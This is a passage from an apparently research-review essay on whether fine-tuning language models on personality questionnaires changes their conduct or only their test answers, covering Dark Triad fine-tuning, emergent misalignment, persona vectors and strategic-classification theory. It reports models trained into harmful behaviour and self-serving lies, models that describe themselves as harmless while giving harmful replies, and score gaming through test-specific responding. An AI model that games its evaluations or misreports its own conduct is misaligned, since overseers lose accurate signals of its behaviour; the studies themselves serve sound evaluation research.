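| Narcissism | 40.3% | 67.5% | 1.62 | 1.81 |
| Psychopathy | 50.2% | 70.6% | 1.53 | 2.02 |
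| All three | 44.3% | 71.9% | 1.44 | 2.31 |

The training data contained no dilemmas and no messages to other players, so these changes are transfer, which is hard to explain if training on a questionnaire teaches a model only how to fill in that questionnaire. They are smaller than the change in scores, though. For the models trained on all three sets, the trait score rose by about 31% of the scale's range, endorsement of unjustified harm by 22% and self-serving lies by 14%. These percentages aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the gain in score reflects some change in disposition and a good deal of test-specific responding.

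The models also varied widely. Among the Machiavellian variants, the standard deviation for unjustified harm was 26.5 percentage points, so some of them probably changed little. The paper's significance tests treat several hundred runs as independent observations, although the runs came from only 63 models, including the seven originals. This makes the results look more certain than they are.

### A general factor and not the target trait

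Every dark variant scored highest on Machiavellianism, whatever its training set, although Lulla and colleagues describe the results as trait-specific profiles. The original models already scored highest on that trait, so the changes in score are more informative than the scores themselves. The rises below are on the five-point scale and equal each variant's average scores minus those of the original models.

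| Training set | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | +1.49 | +0.95 | +1.70 |
| Narcissism | +1.08 | +1.04 | +1.20 |
| Psychopathy | +1.23 | +0.79 | +1.42 |
| All three | +1.26 | +1.11 | +1.41 |

Psychopathy rose the most in every row, and training on Machiavellian items raised it more than training on psychopathy items did. Across the three single-trait sets, the average rise was 1.21 points. Some sets moved all the scores more than other sets did, and some scores moved more easily than others. After allowing for both, training on a trait raised that trait by an extra 0.05 points for Machiavellianism, 0.22 for narcissism and 0.04 for psychopathy, so almost all of the effect was general rather than specific to the trained trait.

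A supporter of the persona view can accept this. Psychologists think the three traits share a "dark core" of putting oneself first and accepting harm to others, so a model that learned about people from text might well have learned the traits together. It's still a problem for a developer who wants to change one trait, because the questionnaire that supplies the training data doesn't determine which trait changes.

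A simpler explanation, which needs no persona, is that the models may have learned to pick whichever answer a decent person would reject. That rule would raise all three scores, the harm figures and the number of lies. But it would also make helpful truths fall sharply, and they fell only from 2.41 to 2.31 in the models trained on all three sets. Even those models endorsed unjustified harm less than half the time. These numbers don't settle the question, because they could still fit a rule that the models followed only sometimes.

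The paper's claim that Machiavellian models became strategically flexible about morality doesn't fit its own figures very well. A model that weighs consequences should accept harm more often when the harm does some good. The original models endorsed harm 27.3 percentage points more often in that case, and the models trained on all three sets 27.6 points more often, but the Machiavellian models only 17.2 points more often. These models became more tolerant of harm in general and less sensitive to whether it did any good.

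The parallel with people is also uneven. Lulla and colleagues gave a longer set of tests to 318 people and used the results of 277 of them to predict each trait. For people left out of the fitting, the predictions accounted for 54% of the variation in psychopathy and 26% in Machiavellianism, but for narcissism they were worse than always guessing the average. Lulla and colleagues still treat the narcissistic models' frequent lying as matching a human pattern. Neither lying nor endorsing harm helped to predict psychopathy in people, yet the psychopathic models ranked second among the variants for both unjustified harm and lying.

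### How much of this is conduct

Even the behavioural tasks involved only hypothetical choices. The model answered with a number or a yes or no, much as it had learned to answer "strongly agree", and no other player lost anything. The researchers left out three interactive games that they had given to people, two about risk and one about control of resources, because each move in those games depends on feedback from the last. They also report that the fine-tuned models had lost some of their general usefulness because they had adapted too closely to the short answers in the training data. The study doesn't show whether the Machiavellian models would manipulate a customer in a long conversation.

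The supplement describes a system prompt that makes the result harder to interpret. The researchers added this instruction before each conversation to keep the models from sticking too closely to the training answers. It described the model as one trained to simulate personality profiles for research and told it that "you will emulate behavioral patterns associated with specific traits". The models were therefore told to generalise in the way the study measured. The paper lists the prompt among the training materials but doesn't specify whether the models also received it during the tests. If they did, some of the effect may be role-play on request. Otherwise, the prompt may have weakened the effect, for the same reason that asking for insecure code prevents emergent misalignment. Giving the prompt to models without fine-tuning would have helped to separate these possibilities.

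Developers usually want the light direction, towards less manipulation and more honesty. The light variants' average score on the Short Dark Triad fell to 1.89. The paper compares this with a baseline of 2.73, but that is also its baseline for Machiavellianism alone. The baselines for the three traits average 2.51, so the fall was probably about 0.6 points rather than 0.8. The supplement charts the light variants' harm and lying, but the paper gives no numbers for them and doesn't discuss them. Its claim of control in both directions therefore rests on questionnaire scores. The original models told about a third of the possible self-serving lies, so their conduct had room to improve.

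### Training on conduct and asking for a description

If answers and conduct share a cause, training a model only on conduct should also change how it describes itself. Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Tell Me About Yourself*. In one experiment, they trained models to take risky options, such as a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one. The training data never described the choices as risky or asked the model about itself. When the researchers asked a trained model to describe its predisposition when choosing between two lotteries, it answered "Risk-seeking", according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026).

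Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of the original experiments on open models. They trained Gemma 2 9B on risky lotteries, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B on insecure code and Gemma 2 27B on a game in which the model tries to make someone say a secret word. Then they asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" The answers matched the training in 100% of cases for lotteries, 85% for code, and 66% and 56% for two different secret words. These results came from a very small change to a single layer of the model, and a much larger change across all layers gave similar results.

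Bozoukov and colleagues also produced the self-descriptions without fine-tuning, by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal state as it wrote. The patterns for lotteries and for code were almost unrelated. With the lottery pattern, the model described its code correctly only 18% to 22% of the time, and with the code pattern, it described its lottery choices correctly 10% to 11% of the time. They suggest that models may adopt "context-specific" personas, which is a weaker claim than that a single persona is behind everything a model does.

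Fine-tuning may teach the model something quite crude. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that in many such experiments it essentially adds one constant pattern that pushes the model towards a general concept. A model with a constant push towards "risk" would take more gambles. It would also answer "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety, without needing any access to its own tendencies. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* instead interprets the results as evidence that the model draws on privileged access to its own internals. In either case the model's self-description and conduct change together, as they must for a trait score to reflect behaviour. On the cruder explanation, though, they might not agree when the questions don't mention the concept.

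A constant push towards one concept can't easily explain the results in *Self-Interpretability* (2025). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make decisions using randomly chosen weights on the options' attributes, then asked the models how much weight they gave each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the weights behind the actual decisions at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For the original models, whose reports can only reflect general knowledge about such decisions, the correlations with the same weights were 0.10 and −0.01. The fine-tuned models' correlations are far from perfect, but much higher than most of those between questionnaires and behaviour in finished models.

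### When the description and the conduct come apart

Emergent misalignment allows a harder test of this view, since the harmful behaviour spreads well beyond the training topic. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code, then retrained them on correct answers or secure code. At each stage they measured how harmful the models' replies to provocative questions were, using the worst of ten replies. They also had the models choose what to do in hypothetical situations and rate themselves on scales such as "harmless" to "harmful".

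Across 15 models, harmfulness correlated at 0.79 with the self-ratings and at 0.90 with the stated choices. These are the strongest figures in favour of a shared cause. But the 15 include original, corrupted and repaired versions of the same three models, so much of the correlation comes from the large jump between stages.

The repair stage is closer to what a developer does when trying to improve a model. It restored the trivia models' self-descriptions almost completely, but their behaviour less than halfway. The harmfulness of their behaviour fell only from 0.71 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, while their self-rated harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14 and their share of harmful choices in hypothetical situations fell from 0.92 to 0.09. The original models had scored close to zero on all three measures. Repair worked much better on the full-sized GPT-4.1, whose harmfulness fell to 0.18.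 The behavioural measure uses the worst of ten replies, so it may exaggerate how harmful a typical conversation with a repaired model would be.

A second study, *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026), makes the link look less dependable. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six narrow kinds of harmful data. They then gave each model descriptions of two AI systems, one well-behaved and one harmful, and asked which it resembled. Models trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous sports advice chose the harmful system in 96% to 100% of trials. This self-description was accurate, since these models gave at least one harmful reply in ten attempts for between 87% and 93% of the test questions.

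Models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the well-behaved system every time, yet they gave harmful replies to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively. When the researchers showed the insecure-code model one of its own replies next to an alternative, it picked its own as likelier 97% of the time if that reply was harmless and 14% of the time if it was very harmful. An initial test with Llama 3.1 70B produced a similar division. On the self-rating scale from Vaugrante's study, however, these models rated themselves as more harmful than the original model rated itself (0.28 to 0.41 against 0.04). Whether the models' self-descriptions matched their conduct therefore depended partly on which test the researchers used.

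Weckauff and colleagues suggest that some training data strengthens the traits behind harmful behaviour without strengthening the traits that shift self-description. Someone who thinks training changes a whole character could instead propose that bad legal advice in the training data suggests a swindler, who would claim to be respectable. Both explanations fit, which is a weakness of the persona account. It can explain both a model that admits to harm and one that denies it, but it doesn't predict which a given dataset will produce.

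### Directions in the model's activations

Researchers have looked inside models for something that could play the part of a persona. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. A direction is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across that list. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) found directions for character traits in *Persona Vectors*, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, summarises the procedure. It begins with a plain description of a trait. Software then produces one group of responses that show the trait and another group that don't, and the persona vector is the difference between the average activations of the two groups:

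v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

Researchers steer the model by multiplying the vector by a number α and adding the result to the model's activations while it writes. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α suppresses it. Researchers can also monitor the model by measuring how far its activations already lie along the vector.

According to Marks and colleagues, Chen's team found such vectors for "evil", sycophancy and a propensity to make things up, and adding a vector produced the matching behaviour. Prompts and training data moved the activations along the same vectors, so both ways of changing the model involved the same representation. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by another team, reports a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that became more active after harmful fine-tuning. Turning the feature up amplified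 the misaligned behaviour, and turning it down suppressed it. The feature also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text, which suggests that the fine-tuning drew on something the model had already learned.

This is good evidence that directions of this kind affect behaviour and that training can shift a model along them. It doesn't establish that the same direction is behind both a model's questionnaire answers and its conduct. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested this directly with four open models of 7 to 8 billion weights. They built directions for risk-taking in nine ways, including Chen's method, and added each one to a model while it filled in questionnaires and, separately, while it played two games. In one game the model decided how many cards to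 flip, and in the other it decided how far to pump up a balloon that might burst. They counted an effect only if it was much larger than the effects of random directions.

Directions from descriptions of a trait changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but never changed behaviour in the games. Directions from the model's own choices in a game changed behaviour in all 16 tests but had only weak and inconsistent effects on the questionnaires. Directions from explicit instructions, such as to flip as many cards as possible, appeared to change both. But when Kocielnik and colleagues removed superficial cues, such as a preference for larger quantities, only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained. They could also combine two directions so that a model described itself as cautious while it gambled, or the reverse. Weckauff and colleagues report a consistent but preliminary finding that,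 in each of their models, the direction for harmful behaviour was nearly at right angles to the one for self-assessment.

The steering results are strong evidence against a single "risk-taker" character that governs both answers and games, at least in small models, but weaker evidence against the persona view in general. Card and balloon games are odd tests of character. Steering directions derived from a model's choices in one game kept only 7% of their effect in another, so they may encode something like "pick a bigger number" rather than a taste for risk. Risk-taking is also probably a smaller part of any character a model has learned than cruelty or dishonesty, which stories portray at length.

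It is still unclear why fine-tuning on risky lotteries changed how Bozoukov and colleagues' model described itself, while the card-game directions hardly did. One possible reason is that the lotteries differ in their sums and odds but all involve risk, so the model may learn that general concept, whereas choices in a card game have little in common except the number of cards. Nobody has yet run both methods on the same task to check this.

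### Selecting a character or training a new habit

Marks and colleagues propose that fine-tuning mostly selects and refines a character that pre-training has already created. In support of this, models use many of the same internal features for the assistant as for people in stories. In one study they cite, adding more descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to the pre-training text made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better. This is among the few results in which behaviour also changed in the desirable direction, although the researchers changed the pre-training text and didn't train the model on answers to a test.

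The more ambitious claim, that the assistant character accounts for everything a model does, is still conjecture, and Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is. Some features appear only in the training that follows pre-training, though one study found that they made up less than 1% of the total. Marks and colleagues also warn that the features researchers can interpret may be disproportionately left over from pre-training, which would bias the evidence in favour of the account. They noticed no weakening of the account during 2025. If developers put more effort into later training, Marks and colleagues find it plausible both that the account will stay as useful as it has been and that it will become much less so.

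One of the alternatives they describe matters for trait scores. Suppose pre-training has produced two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer then trains the model to be well informed but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to portray Alice as a liar, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, in which case neither character lies. Training on a personality test could work the same way if the model learns to switch to a kinder character when a questionnaire appears and return to the old one afterwards. Each character would be consistent, and the model would score well on kindness without treating its users any better.

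## The view that the outcome depends on the easiest way to raise the score

On a third view, training produces whichever change raises the score most easily, so the result can vary with the model and the training data. The change may be in the model's disposition, in how it handles test-like questions, or partly in each. The sceptical studies and the persona studies could therefore both be right about the cases they examined.

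The theory behind this view comes from strategic classification, the study of how people respond to scoring rules. Early models treated every response as a trick, such as a loan applicant changing their file without changing their chance of repaying the loan. Later models allowed responses to change the outcome too, as when an applicant takes a course and learns from it.

### Gaming and improvement

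*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) precisely defines gaming and improvement. In its example, a software company filters job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects, and some applicants find this out and contribute more. If contributing builds skill, they become better engineers, which is improvement. If skilled people merely tend to contribute more, the extra contributions raise the company's prediction of their skill without making them more skilled, which is gaming.

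In the formal version, an applicant with features x (everything the company sees) picks the change a that maximises

f(x + a) − c(a; x)

where f is the company's prediction and c is what the change costs the applicant. The improvement due to the rule is

I(f) = average quality after people respond to f − average quality before

A rule encourages improvement if I(f) is above zero and gaming otherwise. In trait training, the score corresponds to the prediction and the disposition to the quality.

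One might hope to avoid gaming by rewarding only the causes of a quality. That option doesn't exist for a questionnaire, because the score is a result of the disposition and not a cause of it. But Miller and colleagues show that rewarding a mere sign of quality can still produce improvement if the costs favour it. Suppose that practice (x) builds skill, skill shows in a portfolio (z), and the company rewards only the portfolio. Let changes in the two cost the applicant

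½ (1.25x² − 1.5xz + 1.25z²)

The minus sign means that doing both together takes less effort than doing each separately. The applicant does best by raising the portfolio by 1.25 and practice by 0.75, so skill rises by 0.75. If the sign is plus instead, because time spent polishing the portfolio makes practice harder, the portfolio still rises by 1.25 but practice and skill fall by 0.75. The company sees the same gain in both cases.

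Miller and colleagues' main theorem explains why correlations alone aren't enough to design good incentives. A procedure that always found a rule that improves skill, or reported failure if none existed, would also reveal the direction of cause and effect. If applicants could change only their open-source contributions, for example, the procedure would find a rule if contributing builds skill and report failure if it doesn't. Correlations generally can't reveal this, so designing rules that reward improvement is at least as hard as working out what causes what. Miller and colleagues add that the task isn't hopeless, since experiments can settle causal questions.

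### A student who can study or learn tricks

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, show how the design of a test can make improvement the easier way to score higher. In their example, a teacher grades a student on a test and on homework. Studying raises both marks. Cheating on the test raises only the test mark, and copying homework answers from the internet raises only the homework mark. Their model would apply equally well if the student used tricks that suit one test format instead of cheating.

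Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, while an hour of either trick adds 3 points to one mark. The table shows how many points ten hours would add if points grow in proportion to time.

| Ten hours spent on | Test | Homework | Grade if only the test counts | Grade if each counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studying | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Test tricks | 30 | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| Copying homework | 0 | 30 | 0 | 15 |
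| Five hours of each trick | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

A trick earns a higher score than studying on either piece of work alone. With these numbers, though, studying earns the higher overall grade when the test counts for between a third and two thirds of that grade.

If the tricks are good enough, no weighting of the marks will make studying worthwhile. For example, if each trick added 5 points an hour, the student could replace an hour of studying with 24 minutes of each, get the same marks and have 12 minutes left over. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that whenever this kind of substitution isn't possible, some weighted sum of the marks is enough to make the student study.

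The same arithmetic applies to more kinds of work. If ten kinds counted equally, a trick that helped with only one of them would have to earn more than ten times as much there as studying does. A trick that earned 3 points an hour on every kind would still beat studying, however many kinds the teacher added. Adding kinds of work therefore discourages tricks only if the tricks don't carry over between them.

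In these examples the student does one thing or the other, but that all-or-nothing result depends on how the difficulties of separate changes combine. According to *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025), people put all their effort into one feature when the difficulties simply add up, but spread it over every useful feature under other rules in the same family. Suppose the difficulty of changing a model's disposition or its test-specific responding grows with the square of the change, and changing the disposition is three times as hard. The easiest way to raise the score then gets a quarter of the gain from the disposition and the rest from test-specific responding. Under this theory, we should therefore expect partial improvement in many cases, and it needs no special explanation.

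### Learning from what people change

If only experiments can show what a rule will do, using the rule can serve as the experiment. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2021) considers a university that finds two good predictors of success in its past records: high-school grades and the make of car in which an applicant's parents arrive on the visit day. Suppose that good grades help students succeed, while the make of car is only correlated with other advantages. As long as the two predictors vary together, a formula that gives half its weight to each predicts as well as one that uses grades alone.

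Applicants then respond to the formula. If it rewards cars, some rent expensive ones, and students who arrive in expensive cars stop doing better than the rest. The university refits its formula to the new records and gives cars less weight. If the formula rewards grades, applicants work harder at school and do better at university, so grades keep their weight. Bechavod and colleagues prove for a simple linear model that repeated refitting recovers the true effect of every feature that enough people have changed.

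The method has three limits that matter for trait tests. It gives no information about features that nobody changes, so it may never identify a better feature if the formula always rewards the same one. If people always change two features together, it can't show which one made the difference. The changes also have to be real. Bechavod and colleagues exclude deceit, such as cheating on an exam, because a faked improvement never affects the outcome, even if the feature it imitates would.

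An equivalent experiment for a trait test would train on different kinds of items and see which ones change the model's behavior. A developer could make several copies of one model and train each on a single kind of item: plain self-descriptions, self-descriptions that hide the trait, choices between courses of action, or ordinary replies that a judge rates. The developer would train each copy until its score on its own items had risen by the same amount, then test all the copies on tasks that none of them had trained on. A copy trained on neutral text would show what fine-tuning does by itself. If one copy became more honest with customers and another did not, the first copy's items would be better to train on.

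Bechavod and colleagues mention a similar design, in which the rule rewards one feature at a time, but they consider it unrealistic for institutions such as banks. A bank wouldn't ignore most of what it knows about a customer to learn which details matter. The objection hardly applies to a model developer, who can easily copy a model and discard the copies. *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (Yan, Gupta and Lipton, 2023) shows that if researchers already know which variables are directly linked, rewarding one variable per round reveals the direction of every link in as many rounds as there are variables, under certain assumptions about the effort needed to change the variables.

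An item may still be a good measure even if training on it doesn't change a model's behavior in this experiment. It may describe untrained models accurately but be easy to fake. The experiment would show only whether the item is good to train on.

Yan and colleagues also help to explain how training on a result of the disposition could change the disposition itself. In their example, a PhD applicant can take extra mathematics courses, which improve both research ability and the score on the GRE, a standard admission test, or practise GRE questions, which improves only the score. In their simplest model, each unit of coursework raises ability by one point, each point of ability raises the score by k points, and each unit of practice raises the score by one point. If coursework and practice are equally difficult, the applicant does best by doing k times as much coursework as practice. The more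 strongly the score depends on the real quality, the more worthwhile it is to improve that quality. By the same reasoning, an honesty test that a model could pass only by being honest would be a good one to train on.

### Both at once

Many models in this field classify changes to a feature, or changes made by a person, as either gaming or improvement. In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) allow the same change to lead to either. Their model assigns each set of features a probability of being qualified, and a person who changes features takes on the new probability. If the change raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, an unqualified person becomes qualified half the time. The rest of the time, that person gets the favourable decision while still unqualified.

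In a simulation using a dataset about Americans' incomes, an ordinary rule led 4,091 people to change their features, and 1,330 of them (33%) became qualified. A rule trained to encourage improvement led fewer people to change, 2,640, but 2,310 of them (88%) became qualified. A rule designed only to resist gaming had the highest share who became qualified, 725 of 794 (91%), but far fewer people changed. The people, and how hard it was for them to change their features, were the same in each case, so the differences came from the rule.

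These numbers depend on Shrivastava and colleagues' assumption that the link between features and outcomes in the original data still holds after people change. Causal Goodhart is the failure of this assumption. Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, work out when it holds. If a rule uses only causes of the outcome, and those causes are independent of the ones it can't see, people's responses change how common each set of features is but not what outcome those features predict. If the rule uses features that are merely correlated with the outcome, the same features come to predict a different outcome. The simulation shows that gaming and improvement can coexist. It doesn't show how much improvement to expect from training on a trait score, because a trait score is not a cause of conduct.

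### From people to models

Training repeatedly calculates which small adjustment to the weights would improve the training objective, then makes that adjustment. Unlike a job applicant, the model doesn't read the scoring rule or weigh the difficulty of each option, and the theory doesn't need to assume that it wants anything. The closest equivalent to difficulty is the size of the smallest weight change that reaches a given score, since fine-tuning starts from a working model and usually moves its weights only a little. Treating smaller changes as easier is an inference, and there is little direct evidence for it.

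The closest evidence comes from work on emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on risky financial advice, using several schedules for how far the weights move at each step. Some schedules repeatedly raised the step size, which can move a model from one solution to another. The researchers looked for a run that learned the advice at least as well as another but did less harm on other topics, and found no meaningful difference. They also cite Soligo and colleagues, who found that models reach a generally harmful solution much more easily than one confined to the training topic.

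This fits the third view if the broad change is the easier one. But the schedule experiment used one model and one dataset, and Zhang and colleagues accept that their runs may have ended in different solutions that all happened to be harmful. Changing the schedule is also an indirect way to search for a narrower solution.

Another of their results suggests that similarity between inputs may matter as well as the size of the change. Fine-tuning shifted the model's activations in similar directions on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. At the end of each prompt, the shifts were more alike for prompts the model had already represented similarly. If this holds for traits, the effects of training on questionnaire items should spread to other questionnaires before they spread to customer complaints.

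The third view also risks being circular, because its supporters can say that changing the disposition was easy whenever conduct changes and hard whenever it doesn't. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure how easy each route is before seeing the result. They could train one copy of a model to raise its honesty score while penalising any change in its ordinary replies, and train another to raise both the score and the honesty of its replies. The easier route would be the one that needed the smaller change in weights. The view would pass this test if training on the score alone changed the model in the same way as the easier route.

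Two other differences between people and models affect how well the theory applies to models. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the teacher sees marks but not how the student earned them. A teacher who could see how would reward studying directly. A developer who trains on a model's replies to real requests is closer to that teacher's position than one who trains on its questionnaire answers, because the replies are the behavior itself. Secrecy protects a developer even less than it protects a teacher. Kleinberg and Raghavan doubt that a secret rule stays secret, because people can infer it from its decisions. In reinforcement learning, every reward carries information about the rule. If a judge slightly prefers apologetic answers, training will make the model more apologetic even if nobody has noticed the preference.

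### What the view predicts

The following predictions are inferences from this theory, and studies of language models can check them.

Transparent items, which name the trait they measure, need only a one-word or one-number answer, and the earlier evidence suggests that models readily recognise what they measure. A small change that links desirable traits to agreement could therefore raise the score. If so, training on transparent items should raise the score far more than it changes conduct, and the gains should be smaller on items that hide the trait. The fine-tuning on Dark Triad questionnaires fits the first part of this prediction, since harmful choices in scenarios rose, but less than the scores did. Evidence that training on transparent items changes conduct as much as training on conduct itself would count against the prediction.

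For the same total number of examples, training on more kinds of task should change a model's behaviour more on tasks absent from the training data. A habit that makes the model look honest only when it summarises contracts raises the score little if the training also covers medical questions, complaints and quarrels, whereas honesty raises it on all of them. The exception is a trick that works on every task, such as a frank tone that a judge mistakes for candour. Adding tasks wouldn't remove that trick unless some of them exposed it, for example by letting the judge check the model's statements against the facts.

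If a model can tell test questions from ordinary use, training can raise its score by changing its answers to test questions and leaving the rest of its behaviour alone. The results on emergent misalignment are evidence against expecting such a narrow change, because there the broad change seems to have been easier. A conditional change is more likely when the training examples themselves differ between settings, for instance when they combine candid answers to honesty questions with evasive answers to customers. A model could then fit both sets only by behaving differently in the two settings.

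Gaming should also change what a given score means. If training has mostly changed how a model responds on the test, a model that scores 4 after training should behave worse than one that scored 4 without it. The two should behave about the same if training has mostly changed the disposition.

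## Does changing the weights do what a personality prompt does not?

Han and colleagues used prompts to raise a trait score and saw little change in behaviour. The studies in which behaviour changed along with the score, such as the one by Lulla and colleagues, used fine-tuning. So sceptics and supporters of the persona view may disagree partly because they studied different interventions. A prompt might change how a model describes itself without changing how it decides, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights that produce both.

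### Personality prompts and what they move

Han and colleagues used trait keywords to write a system prompt describing an agreeable character, and gave it to their 12 tuned models. They then repeated the personality questionnaires and the sycophancy task, which tests whether a model drops its answer to a moral dilemma when a user disagrees. They did the same with a character high in self-regulation, replacing the sycophancy task with the card game that measures risk-taking.

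Their analysis estimates a coefficient, beta, for how well each score predicts whether the model had the special prompt or a default one. A model one standard deviation higher on a score has e^beta times the odds of having had the special prompt. Beta was 3.95 for agreeableness (p < 0.001), which multiplies the odds by about 52, and 0.03 for sycophancy (p = 0.67), which multiplies them by 1.03. The questionnaire score therefore identified the prompt almost every time, while the behaviour score was no help in identifying it.

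The result depended somewhat on the wording. Across the three wordings Han and colleagues tried, the beta for sycophancy ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, with at least one highly significant result. Even a beta of 0.32 raises the odds by only 38%. The self-regulation prompt raised self-reported self-regulation (betas of 2.2 to 2.9) but had no significant effect on risk-taking under any wording. Its effect on the questionnaires also wasn't very precise, since conscientiousness scores were a clearer sign of the prompt than self-regulation scores were.

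The sycophancy task is a hard test for a personality prompt, because Kocielnik's results suggest that models may have no stable tendency to conform in it. An agreeable character could also keep its view of a moral dilemma and express it kindly.

Serapio-García and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable result, finding that trait levels set by a prompt also show in the text a model generates. Han and colleagues modelled their prompts partly on that group's earlier work, so the difference in results probably comes less from the type of prompt than from the outcome each study measured.

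### Why style can change when decisions don't

A weak influence can be obvious in a model's writing style without visibly changing its decisions, because a page of text contains hundreds of small choices, many of them nearly even, while a decision task records one choice that may not be close. Suppose, for illustration, that a prompt adds one unit to the log odds (the logarithm of the odds) of the more agreeable option every time the model chooses. A model that would have stood by its answer to a dilemma with a probability of 95% now does so with a probability of 87%. If researchers always take its most probable answer, they see no change. When the model writes a letter, the same change in log odds raises the probability of the warmer of two equally likely phrases from 50% to 73%. After a few dozen such choices, any reader will notice the warmth.

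Whether a model's writing or its decisions matter more depends on the trait. Warmth is largely a matter of manner, so warm letters are good evidence of warm conduct. Honesty and sycophancy concern what a model asserts or concedes, and a model can sound candid while saying something false. A developer who wants an honest model should therefore care more about its decisions.

But prompts can change a model's choices as well as its style. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two answers under pairs of prompts that differed in one attribute, such as a higher or lower tolerance for risk. They measured the effect as the change in the log odds of an answer. They tested 57 attributes on seven open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, each before and after the later stages of training.

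Attributes shifted the answers, and the average effect after training was between 0.76 and 4.96 times the effect before it. The effects also depended on wording. In all six models that Zhou and colleagues tested this way, a pattern learned from one wording predicted the answers under a new wording less well than a pattern learned afresh from that wording. The models answered questions about opinions, decisions and social judgements in character, so the test resembles a questionnaire more than an observation of conduct. Even so, the results are evidence against the idea that persona prompts change only style.

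How much a prompt can do also depends on the model's earlier training. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) compares families of models with and without reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics. The models with this training performed more evenly across 16 persona prompts, but they played a character less faithfully when the task called for one. This is only a correlation, because the comparison uses existing models that also differ in other ways. If the pattern holds, a prompt's weak effect on a model may be due more to that model than to a limit of prompting in general.

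### Prompts and training on the same models

Studies of prompts and studies of fine-tuning use different models, traits and tasks. *More Than Just Style* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed most of these differences by applying both methods to the same models. Its benchmark, SPACE, uses two opposed preferences, Thinking and Feeling, from the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a popular questionnaire that sorts people into personality types. Thinking stands for logic and consistency, and Feeling for personal values and consideration of others.

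The study used DPO to make a Thinking and a Feeling variant of Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The training data held 12,159 pairs of replies, with one reply in each style. For comparison, the original models were given a short prompt before each task, such as "Make decisions using objective logic and consistency". The prompts could be tested on the questionnaire for only three of the models.

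Damage to a model's abilities could also change its choices, so Liu and colleagues tested the models on science questions, reading comprehension and school mathematics. Of the 24 changes after training, 22 were smaller than 1.2 percentage points, and the largest was a fall of 2.25. Prompts lowered the science scores in all six cases, by up to 5.65 points. The mathematics test is a weak check on the Qwen models because the unmodified 7B version answered only 15.5% of the problems correctly.

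The main tasks have three levels. In interpretation tasks, the model judges, for example, whether an indirect reply to a question means yes, no, or yes under some condition, or is unclear. Individual decisions include lotteries and a choice between two gambling machines after seeing one result from one machine and three from the other. Interactive tasks include responding to a film recommendation.

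The table shows the gap between the Feeling and Thinking versions of a model under each method, in percentage points calculated from the reported rates. For the questionnaire, this is the gap in the share of Feeling answers to 46 items. For the machines, it is the gap in how often the model picked the machine with fewer results, which Thinking versions did more often. For indirect replies, it is the gap in how often the model answered "unclear", which Feeling versions did more often.

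| Model | Questionnaire: training | Questionnaire: prompt | Machines: training | Machines: prompt | Indirect replies: training | Indirect replies: prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 43 | 85 | 53 | 15 | 70 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 24 | 80 | 18 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15 | 93 | 7 | 14 | 4 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | not tested | 34 | 30 | 58 | 7 |

Prompts moved questionnaire scores two to six times as far as training did, but moved the choices much less than the scores. In Llama 3.2 3B, the prompts produced a gap of 85 points on the questionnaire and 3 points in judging indirect replies, a difference similar to that in Han's study. Training the same model produced gaps of 43 points on the questionnaire and 70 points in judging indirect replies. For each point gained on the questionnaire, training moved the choices further than prompting did in all three models where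 the comparison is possible.

Training did not always move the choices further in absolute terms than prompting did. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the prompts had two to four times as much effect as training on both tasks. The training had only small effects on either Qwen model's judgements of indirect replies. A developer who prompted Qwen and fine-tuned Llama could easily misjudge how the two methods compare.

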